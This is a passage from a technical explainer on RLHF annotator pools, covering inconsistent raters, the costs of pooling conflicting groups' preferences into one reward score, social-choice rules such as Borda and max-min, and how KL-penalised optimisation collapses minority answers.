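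PRISM contains 683 cases in which a participant rated two closely similar exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. This may be less erratic than it looks, because participants rated up to four answers side by side, and an ordinary greeting may score well next to a bad answer and poorly next to a good one.

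The second dataset, PluriHarms, avoids that problem because its 100 annotators rated how harmful a prompt was, from 0 to 100, with no answers to compare. When two prompts made the same request in different words, an annotator's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0.

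When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict of harmful or harmless changed for 18.6% of prompts. The average harm rating also rose, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. The average gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the pool was about 13 points, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that. The abstract mistakenly presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering.

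Inconsistency need not account for all of the 18.6%, because removing any group of annotators, even one chosen at random, can change a close verdict. The link between consistency and strictness may also be partly an effect of the scale. Somebody who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to contradict themselves by 15 points, so strict annotators will tend to look consistent. A developer who filtered out inconsistent annotators might therefore be selecting for strictness as well as care.

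Random contradictions tend to cancel out as judgments accumulate, even if the judgments come from the same few people. Contradictions associated with leniency instead push the average in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting for those traits. They did not train a model on the filtered data and leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

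### More items or more annotators per item

To detect contradictions and disagreements, a developer has to pay for several judgments of the same item, which leaves less money for new items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off for tests that compare finished models. They fitted a simulation to five sets of human judgments, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. One simulated model's answers had the same spread as the human judgments, and the other's had the same spread with some noise added. The researchers looked for the fewest judgments a test needs to tell the two models apart, and the best way to divide those judgments between items and people.

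The best balance between more items and more people per item depended on what the test measured. In a set of judgments about offensive language, a test of whether a model matched the majority's answer needed 2,500 judgments and worked best with two people per item. A test that compared the full spread of answers needed only 1,000 and worked best with 140 people per item. Finding out what most people think therefore generally requires more items, while finding out how people divide requires more people per item.

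Pandita, Korn and colleagues recommend more than ten annotators per item for the second purpose. They based this on how rarely a test's result would arise by chance. When they judged the same test by the width of its confidence intervals, five to eight annotators per item worked best in four of the five datasets. Their simulation also treats judgments of different items as independent. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption, the best number of annotators per item often rose, for instance from 9 to 20 on one measure in the toxicity data.

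Training is different because a reward model has to learn from the judged prompts how to score new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. As the share of wrong labels rose, relabeling old images became more useful than adding new ones. But each digit has one right label, so repeated labels correct mistakes, while repeated judgments of how blunt an answer should be also measure real disagreement. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large enough budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated judgments.

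For InstructGPT, OpenAI had a single annotator judge most comparisons. Either 40 people or 4,000 could have supplied one judgment per comparison. With 200,000 comparisons and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between judgments by the same annotator, a pool of 40 provides the equivalent of about 400 independent judgments, and a pool of 4,000 about 34,000. But for the larger pool, OpenAI would have had to recruit and train a hundred times as many people, and could not have kept in close contact with each of them.

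## Fitting one reward score to people who disagree

The reward model gives each answer a single score, however a developer divides its budget between items and annotators. When annotators disagree because they want different things, that score has to represent all their preferences.

### Two groups and one score

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. Group 1 makes up 70% of the public and favours A. Group 2, the other 30%, favours B. Each person picks their group's favourite 90% of the time. A developer recruits annotators in the same proportions, collects many comparisons and fits a reward model.

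Group 1 picks A in 90% of its comparisons, which is 63% of the total. Group 2 picks A in 10% of its comparisons, which adds 3%. A therefore wins 66% of all comparisons, and under the Bradley–Terry model its lead over B is

$$\log\frac{0.66}{0.34}\approx 0.66$$

(The match between 66% and 0.66 is a coincidence.) A reward model fitted only to group 1 would score A 2.20 points above B, and one fitted only to group 2 would score B 2.20 points above A. The pooled score fits a population in which everyone mildly prefers A and chooses it 66% of the time, but it fits neither group. If the data don't record who made each comparison, nobody can tell that population from one with two opposed groups.

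| Share of group 1 / group 2 in the pool | A wins | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 70 / 30 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50 / 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 40 / 60 | 42% | −0.32 |

If the public is 70/30 but the pool is 90/10, the reward model more than doubles A's lead, from 0.66 to 1.52, but still ranks the answers correctly. If the public is 40/60 and the pool is 70/30, B should lead by 0.32 but A leads by 0.66, so the reward model ranks the less popular answer first. Training then moves the language model towards that answer, and a smaller β moves it further.

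This reversal is the harm specific to an unrepresentative pool. Recruiting more annotators from the same source would not fix it. Even a random pool of 40 people, however, would rarely get the order wrong.

A representative pool prevents the reversal, but in the 70/30 public the score still contradicts group 2's preference, even if the developer asks everyone. Some developers widen A's lead further by recording only the majority verdict for each pair. With five annotators per pair, that would raise A's share of wins from 66% to 78% and its lead to 1.27.

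### What a shared score costs each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived minimum costs for this kind of pooling. They start from the arithmetic above, in which the pooled preference is an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. They then prove a limit on how closely the pooled reward model can match the one that fits group *u*:

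$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

φ\* are the parameters of the pooled reward model, and φ\*_u are those of the group's own model. The group's share of the pool is η(u), and *D* is an upper limit on the size of the features, the numbers the reward model uses to describe an answer. The last term, ε, measures how distinctive the group is. For a single pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference between the rates at which they choose A. To get ε, Chakraborty and colleagues take group *u*'s distance from some comparison group and subtract the largest distance between that comparison group and any third group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the example.

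The minimum mismatch is thus larger for distinctive groups and for small ones. In the 70/30 pool it is 0.14/*D* for group 2 and 0.06/*D* for group 1. In the 90/10 pool, group 2's minimum rises to 0.18/*D*. The actual mismatch can be much larger. In the simplest reward model, which has one feature (1 for A, 0 for B), *D* is 1 and the only parameter is A's lead. The 70/30 pool's lead of 0.66 is 2.86 points away from group 2's −2.20, about 20 times the minimum of 0.14.

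A second bound concerns the finished language model. It compares how well group *u* does, on its own reward less the KL penalty, with a model trained for that group alone and with the model trained on the pooled score, and sets a minimum for the difference, *G_u*:

$$G_u\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi\,(1-\eta(u))}{64\,D^2 L_\pi\,\beta^2}$$

λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which shows how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and *L_π* is a further constant. The formula is a better guide to direction than to size. Reward models built on language models have thousands of features (Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the smallest eigenvalue of so large a matrix may be close to zero, which would leave almost no guaranteed gap. The formula also grows without limit as β shrinks, although a group can hardly lose more than the difference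 between its best and worst answers. The constants therefore cannot stay fixed when β is very small.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. They show that one model trained on a single reward cannot serve each group as well as a model of its own would. But if group 1 wants A and group 2 wants B in reply to the same prompt, no single model can serve both groups that well, however it is trained. A larger annotator pool would not change the result, because the problem comes from combining conflicting preferences.

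Their experiment with GPT-2 is more worrying in practice. They simulated two groups of annotators judging film reviews. The majority preferred positive reviews and barely cared about length, while the minority preferred short reviews and barely cared whether they were positive. Short, positive reviews would have suited both groups, but after training on a single reward pooled from both, the model wrote very positive reviews without regard to length.

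### Votes without strength of feeling

With two answers, the pooled score follows the majority. With more than two, it follows a voting rule that the developer may never have meant to choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the instructions the annotator received are another. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count:

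$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and *p(a,b)* is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers *a* to *b*. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average chance of winning a comparison. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and a developer who compares all pairs equally often.

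A Borda count can pick an answer with a lower average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income college students. Suppose 80% of customers gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer about something else, and the other 20% gain 10 units from an answer about the grant. The answer about something else wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but its average benefit is 0.8 units, against 2 units for the answer about the grant.

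This ranking arises partly because the company's customers are richer than students in general. But a pool with exactly the right share of low-income students would produce the same ranking as long as they were a minority, because each comparison records which answer a person prefers and not how much it matters to them.

Strength of feeling does leave a trace when people are less reliable about weak preferences than strong ones, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the trace is not enough. In their example, three equally common types of reader value summaries of different lengths:

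| Summary | Reader type 1 | Reader type 2 | Reader type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but ranks first, because it narrowly beats each of the others in direct comparisons. Readers of types 1 and 3 choose it over the short summary 73% of the time, and readers of type 2 choose it 5% of the time, for 50.3% overall. It beats the long summary by the same margin. Readers of type 2 cannot choose the short summary more than 100% of the time, however much they prefer it, so a strong preference counts for only a little more than a moderate one.

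The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. To see how often this might happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treated the options as competing answers, and estimated how much each political group valued each option. Changing the mix of options in the comparisons could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. They trained no language model for this test, and their estimates rest on an assumed model of how people choose. Still, the results suggest that the same annotators could produce a different ranking if they were given different pairs to judge, even with unlimited data.

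Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from comparisons that do not identify the annotators. Two hypothetical populations show why. In the first, everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 52.2% of the time, so A has the higher average reward. In the second, 80% of people pick A 65% of the time, and the other 20% pick B 99% of the time. A again wins 52.2% of comparisons, so the two datasets would look identical, but the minority's preference is so strong that B has the higher average reward, by 0.42 points.

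This analysis treats the consistency of people's choices as a measure of how much they care, which is open to doubt. A careful annotator with a mild preference may choose the same answer every time, and a careless one with a strong preference may sometimes choose the answer they like less. Even data that identify each annotator measure strength of preference only if this assumption holds.

### Choosing a rule on purpose

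Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use one of its standard measures, distortion, to assess how far an alignment method can fall short of the best average welfare. In the Pell Grant example, the best answer brings 2 units and the chosen one 0.8, a ratio of 2.5. If the grant were worth 100 units to each low-income student, the ratio would be 25. The ratio can grow without limit if there is no limit on how much a minority has at stake.

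Distortion is a total for the whole population, so it does not show who bears the loss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out the consequences person by person. They measure a person's welfare by how much better off a model leaves them than a coin flip between the two answers would. In the 70/30 example, let *t* be the model's chance of giving answer A, minus one half. Each member of group 1 then gains 2.20*t* and each member of group 2 loses the same amount. Different aims lead to different models:

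- To maximise average welfare, the model should always give A (*t* = 0.5). Members of group 1 gain 1.10 each and members of group 2 lose 1.10.
- If the developer rules out any loss above 0.55, the model may give A at most 75% of the time.
- To protect whoever is worst off, the model should give A and B equally often, and nobody gains or loses.

With many prompts, *t* becomes a list of numbers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's impact. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, so finding the best model is a linear optimisation problem of a kind economists know how to solve. A limit on harm to a person or group is one more constraint. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to find a model that produces the chosen impact.

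The same framework covers dishonest annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. Someone who likes long summaries best but fears that medium ones will win can claim to prefer short ones to medium ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify rules that remove this incentive. One holds a vote on each query and counts only the direction of each person's preference, so exaggerating doesn't help. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preference. In the earlier example it would choose A 70% of the time, and nobody could gain by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked.

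The framework assumes that each person's preferences are a linear function of known features of the answers. It also requires the developer to know each person's or group's preferences separately and to have an estimate of the questions users will ask. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply it to previously collected preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Developers have usually trained reward models on anonymous comparisons, and for these the framework is mainly useful for identifying what information is missing.

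### When more annotators make training harder

A larger random pool of annotators gives a better estimate of average opinion, but not necessarily a better trained model. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of annotators while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. In separate runs, they trained reward models on judgments from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowdworkers, who compared short clips of simulated bodies walking, running or hopping. They then trained controllers to move the bodies.

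Three ordinary reward models did worse as the annotator pool grew. PrefMMT, the strongest of them, which takes account of a whole clip at once, fell most sharply. The performance of Yuan and colleagues' model, PrefMoE, barely changed. It has four scoring modules, called experts, and a router that sets how much weight each expert gets for a given clip. PrefMoE and PrefMMT were about level with ten annotators, but with 100, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 and PrefMMT 77.4 on the benchmark's scale.

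The two-group example suggests one reason for the decline. Annotators from a single group choose their favourite 90% of the time, but in a 70/30 pool A wins only 66% of comparisons. To be equally sure which answer annotators prefer overall, a developer needs about 16 times as many comparisons from the mixed pool as from a single group. If the number of comparisons is fixed, adding annotators with different tastes makes each one less informative.

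It is uncertain how far this carries over to chatbots. The benchmark measures how well the body moves by a standard fixed in advance, not how satisfied the annotators are. If new annotators cared about something else, such as smooth movement, the score could fall even though the reward model represented people better. Yuan and colleagues report variation over five training runs but do not say whether each run drew a new set of annotators, which matters a good deal with only ten.

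PrefMoE's stability is not clear evidence that it captured different tastes. Its router responds to the clip, not the annotator, so the model predicts the same scores for two people who disagree about a pair of clips. PrefMoE is also more robust to plain errors, which a crowd of 100 may make more often. When Yuan and colleagues reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, it kept 88% of its performance and PrefMMT kept 74%. The test with larger crowds does show that adding annotators without adding comparisons can make a reward model less useful, at least when success has a fixed definition.

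### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a modest change to the reward model, called distributional preference learning. It estimates a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range should be narrow when everyone shares a mild preference and wide when people split into two camps.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, combining the two kinds of judgment without telling the reward model which was which. The method still detected the difference. It also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, and the reward model favoured jailbroken answers far less often when the researchers marked down answers with a wide range of scores. A wide range is a sign that people disagree,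 but somebody still has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' own remedy settles that question in favour of the group that does worst. They sort the annotators into groups with an algorithm that alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward model to each group. The language model then trains on this objective:

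$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where *r_u* is group *u*'s reward. Training raises the score of whichever group is currently lowest. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this outperformed earlier methods with GPT-2 and with Tulu2-7B, a larger open model.

Max-min training requires comparing one group's reward with another's, but preference comparisons show only the differences between a group's scores for different answers. Adding 3 points to all of group 2's scores would therefore fit its choices equally well. In the 70/30 example, if each group's favourite scores 1.10 and the other answer scores −1.10, max-min training gives A and B equally often. If both of group 2's scores are 3 points higher, group 1 is always the worse off, so the model always gives A. Shirali and colleagues prove that a weighted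 average is the only way to combine groups' rewards that avoids this kind of ambiguity. Max-min training thus needs an extra assumption about where each group's scale begins. It also protects a group of 1% as much as a group of 40%, which some developers would see as the purpose and others as a flaw.

In practice, max-min training protects small groups poorly. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the method needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the groups near parity. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons gets a reward model fitted to only those comparisons, so training relies on a poor estimate of what the group wants.

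Mukherjee and colleagues let groups benefit from each other's data by using a reward model with one layer learned from everyone's comparisons and a small set of weights for each group. If both the majority and the minority like correct answers, the majority's data help the model recognise correctness for the minority too. The error bounds for this model shrink as the whole dataset grows, while those for separate reward models shrink as each group's own data grow. For a group with 1% of the data, the bound for a separate model is about ten times as wide.

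They compared the methods on film reviews and school maths problems, using simulated groups whose true preferences they knew. In the maths test, the majority mostly wanted short solutions and the minority mostly wanted solutions that guide the reader with questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Max-min training that used the true preferences instead of estimating them reached 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

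| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The shared layer helped most where the minority was smallest, and in the maths test it did slightly worse than separate reward models once the minority reached 15%. The max-min scores for maths are also erratic. A minority of 5% should not do much worse than one of 1%, so luck in training probably explains some of the differences. By design, both groups valued short reviews in one test and correct solutions in the other, and real groups may have less in common.

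Protecting the worst-off group also takes more data, because the developer must first find out which group that is. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of comparisons for this, which grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands out from the next. Halving Δ therefore multiplies the number by about 16.

### Learning each annotator's scale

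People can also differ in how they use a rating scale, even when they agree about the answers. On a slider from 1 to 100, one person's "good" may be 60 and another's 90. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this without retraining the reward model. It fits two figures for each person: an offset for how generously they rate in general, and a slope for how much their ratings change when the reward model's score changes. It then pulls each person's figures towards the average, most strongly for people with few ratings, whose own figures are unreliable.

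For 1,394 participants in the PRISM dataset, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. The offsets alone reduced it by 7.5%. Knowing how generously someone rates helps predict their ratings, but it is little help in predicting which answers they prefer.

By design, the correction does not change the model's predictions for preference comparisons. A person's offset and slope preserve the order of the answers, provided the slope is positive, so the corrected model predicted 68.3% of choices correctly, the same as before. In the two-group example, it would still rank A above B for members of group 2, because calibration adjusts for differences in scale but not in taste.

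Raj's correction reliably helped only when a person had given at least five ratings, and with three it made predictions worse. It also increased the error for 28% of annotators. People with unusual but genuine views and few ratings are at particular risk because the method moves them towards the average, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority annotators where their views matter for a decision. The method more than doubled the error for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B and trained to predict how coherent an answer was. A developer could not correct by demographic group instead, because traits such as age, region and education explained almost none of the differences between people's scales.

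### Training on every group's verdict

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model to correct. Shirali and colleagues asked whether training the language model directly on comparisons could still produce the model with the highest average reward. They assumed favorable data, in which someone from every group judges every pair of answers.

A developer can recover the groups' average lead for one answer over another by using only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose there are two equal groups, and one picks A 90% of the time and the other 30%. Both pick A in 27% of cases and both pick B in 7%. The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, which is the sum of the two groups' leads for A in log-odds (2.20 and −0.85), so half of it is the average lead. However, this method discards the other 66% of the data, and the loss grows with more groups. With ten groups, each evenly divided on some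 question, all ten would agree only about once in 500 comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues then prove that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three groups. Any training objective of this direct kind that would reach the right model given unlimited data must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree, and those comparisons are the reason a developer would want a varied pool.

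Shirali and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. Ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new method on 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The comparison favors the new method, because for each pair they redrew the simulated users' choices until all three agreed, which can't be done with real annotators.

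They suggest two less demanding methods. A developer can train a reward model for each group, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every comparison, but the developer must train and store several models, and each group must supply enough data to train its own. The developer can instead use an approximate correction, which estimates how much annotators differ and adjusts DPO accordingly. In a small simulation with 40 possible answers, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, and the correction moved it towards the two answers with the highest average reward.

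The approximate correction requires the developer to know only which comparisons came from the same person. That is possible with PRISM and Community Alignment, but not with the InstructGPT or Anthropic data.

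## How optimisation turns a majority preference into the only answer

Suppose a developer has avoided every problem described so far, so that the annotator pool is large and matches the public, and the reward model reproduces the annotators' choices exactly. In the example of two opposed groups, A wins 66% of comparisons and scores 0.66 points above B. How often the trained model gives B then depends on how strongly the developer optimises and how often the reference model gave B.

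### The end point of penalised training

The penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution. Writing the reward as β log *e*^(r/β) puts the reward and the penalty inside one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The expression under the fraction line is not yet a probability, because it does not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its total, *Z(x)*, makes it one:

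$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z(x)* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on the trained model. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* maximises the objective.

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With two answers and a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is easiest to read as odds:

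$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *p* is the share of comparisons that A wins. In the example the annotators' odds are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94 to 1. With β at 1, these odds enter the formula unchanged. With β at 0.1, the formula raises them to the tenth power, which gives about 760 to 1. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

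| β | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | 80% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 81% | 21% |
| 1 | 66% | 89% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 94% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.5% |

The trained model matches the annotators in only one of these twelve cases, where the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is exactly 1. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model. With a small β, the reference model hardly matters and the trained model almost never gives B, although 30% of the public prefer it.

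A value of 0.1 is not extreme. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used 0.05, following OpenAI's project on summarising text. (A different Kirk led the PRISM study.) At 0.05, with a reference model split evenly between A and B, the formula would give B about once in 577,000 answers.

Such figures describe the end point of perfect training, and developers may stop well before it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model has overfitted its data and predicts reward gaps twice as wide as the true ones, the effect is the same as halving β.

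### What a better pool can still change

Under strong optimisation, the minority answer, B, nearly disappears even if the annotator pool is representative. If group 1 makes up 90% of the pool instead of the correct 70%, A wins 82% of comparisons. With an even reference model and β at 1, the trained model then gives A 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the correct pool, so correcting the pool makes a visible difference. With β at 0.1, the correction raises B's frequency from about one answer in 4 million to one in 760, so hardly any user would see B either way.

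The make-up of the pool matters far more when it changes which answer is ahead, because strong optimisation then almost completely reverses the model's behaviour. If 40% of the public prefers A and the pool is representative, A wins 42% of comparisons, and with β at 0.1 the trained model gives A 4% of the time. If 70% of the pool prefers A instead, the model gives A 99.9% of the time.

Optimisation magnifies sampling error in the same way. Suppose the public is evenly divided between answers A and B, and the developer asks 40 randomly chosen people once each. Chance alone produces a split of 22 to 18 or wider nearly two times in three. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model gives A 88% of the time if A gets 22 votes and 12% of the time if it gets 18. With 4,000 people, a typical chance deviation is 0.8 percentage points, and the model would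 give the answer with more votes about 58% of the time. A larger pool therefore does help preserve the less popular answer on close questions, provided optimisation isn't too strong. With β at 0.01, even a true majority of 51% becomes 98% of the model's answers.

### A bias that needs no narrow pool

Xiao and colleagues show that the KL penalty is enough to produce a bias even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The reference model's odds multiply the annotators' odds, so any leaning the reference model picked up from internet text or from imitating example answers carries over into the trained model, even if no annotator shares it. Earlier work had mostly attributed bias to the reward model, either because a single score cannot express conflicting preferences or because the reward model overfits limited data.

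"Collapse" can also mean something slightly different from the effect of a small β. In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer almost no probability. Multiplying a number close to zero by a moderate reward factor leaves it close to zero, so the answer almost never appears even if most annotators prefer it. This can happen even when β is 1. A developer who raises β to protect a minority view is therefore relying on the reference model to express it.

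Stopping training early reduces the bias, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it cannot remove it, because the target of the training is itself biased. They also show that a different penalty does not help in general. An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging some convex function of the ratio of their probabilities, and the KL divergence is one member of this family. Whichever member a developer chooses, the reference model's probability still multiplies the result. (Their formula leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which matters for most f-divergences, but restoring it does not remove the reference model's influence.)

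The choice of divergence can still make the bias much smaller. One alternative, the forward KL divergence, averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the trained model abandons an answer that the reference model often gives. In the two-group example with an even reference model and β at 0.1, B's share is 0.13% under the ordinary penalty and 7% under the forward KL penalty. With β at 1, the forward KL penalty gives A 65% of the time, slightly below the annotators' 66%. The bias remains, as Xiao and colleagues argue, but a minority answer with a 7% share has not collapsed.

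### Matching the annotators' proportions

Xiao and colleagues' own solution is a penalty that makes the trained model reproduce the reward model's proportions exactly. They start from the outcome they want, in which each answer's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its reward, and work backwards to the penalty that would produce it. This leads to a differential equation whose only useful solution is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability:

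$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of −log π is the model's entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. The objective of this method, called preference matching, contains no reference model and no β to adjust. In the two-group example, the optimal model gives answer A 66% of the time.

Applying it directly made the models produce bad text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's successive words are, rose to about 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, a small open model, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. One answer from the larger Llama-2-7B was just the word "thank" repeated. Almost all possible strings of words are nonsense, and the reward model has never learned to score nonsense, so without a reference model nothing rules it out.

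The revised method therefore adds a threshold, α. The entropy term applies to answers that the reference model gives a probability of at least α, and the usual penalty for departing from the reference model applies to the rest. The fix works, but which answers count as plausible again depends on the reference model. A minority view that the reference model rarely expresses may fall below the threshold and get no protection from the entropy term.

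To test the method, Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public version of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. For each test prompt, they drew two answers and compared how strongly the language model and the reward model favoured one over the other. Their measure, preference matching divergence, is zero when the two models' preferences match exactly.

| Model and setting | Matching divergence, standard RLHF | With preference matching | Average length in tokens, before and after | Entropy, before and after |
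|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, α = 0.3 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 1.85 → 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but both models remained far from a match. Their answers got longer, and entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, fell even though the method should raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may push the model to concentrate on answers that are already likely under the reference model.

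The OPT result also has a less obvious limitation. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before measuring the match, reasoning that a trained reward model is imperfect and the rescaled scores may be closer to people's true preferences. With β at 0.1, this multiplies every gap between rewards by ten. If the reward model were accurate, as in the two-group example, the target would then be 99.9% for A, and a perfect match would itself be preference collapse.

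### The unexplained role of length

Xiao and colleagues report that collapse is common in practice. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They say the exact cause is unclear and offer length as a possible explanation. A language model builds an answer from tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, an answer that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

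If length is the reason, much of the measured effect may not be a loss of opinions. A model could recommend tea half the time, in many different wordings, and still give almost no probability to any one long recommendation of tea. Comparing the probabilities of two texts therefore does not show how often the model expresses either view. To measure that, a researcher would have to collect many answers and sort them by view.

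Answer length may also explain part of the improvement. The average never exceeded 257 tokens in Xiao and colleagues' tests, which suggests a cap, and with preference matching most averages were close to that figure. Once nearly all answers are about equally long, differences in length can no longer produce lopsided probabilities, so the measured match could improve even if the model's opinions stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues list the effect of length as a question for further work.

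### Whether to match at all

If a model has no information about who is asking and each person wants a single suggestion, collapse serves more people than matching the annotators' proportions does. In the 70/30 public, a model that always answers A gives 70% of people their group's favourite. A model that answers A 66% of the time does so for only 56%, because it often gives B to members of group 1 and A to members of group 2.

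Xiao and colleagues limit their aim to prompts where the reply depends on opinion or preference. Even there, the value of matching depends on how the answers are used. The restaurant chain choosing between a vegan and a meat dish would learn more from being told once that most people prefer the meat dish and a third prefer the vegan one than from a model that recommends the vegan dish one time in three. Matching makes most sense when the answers matter collectively, for example when thousands of students ask for essay ideas or when researchers use a model to simulate a population.

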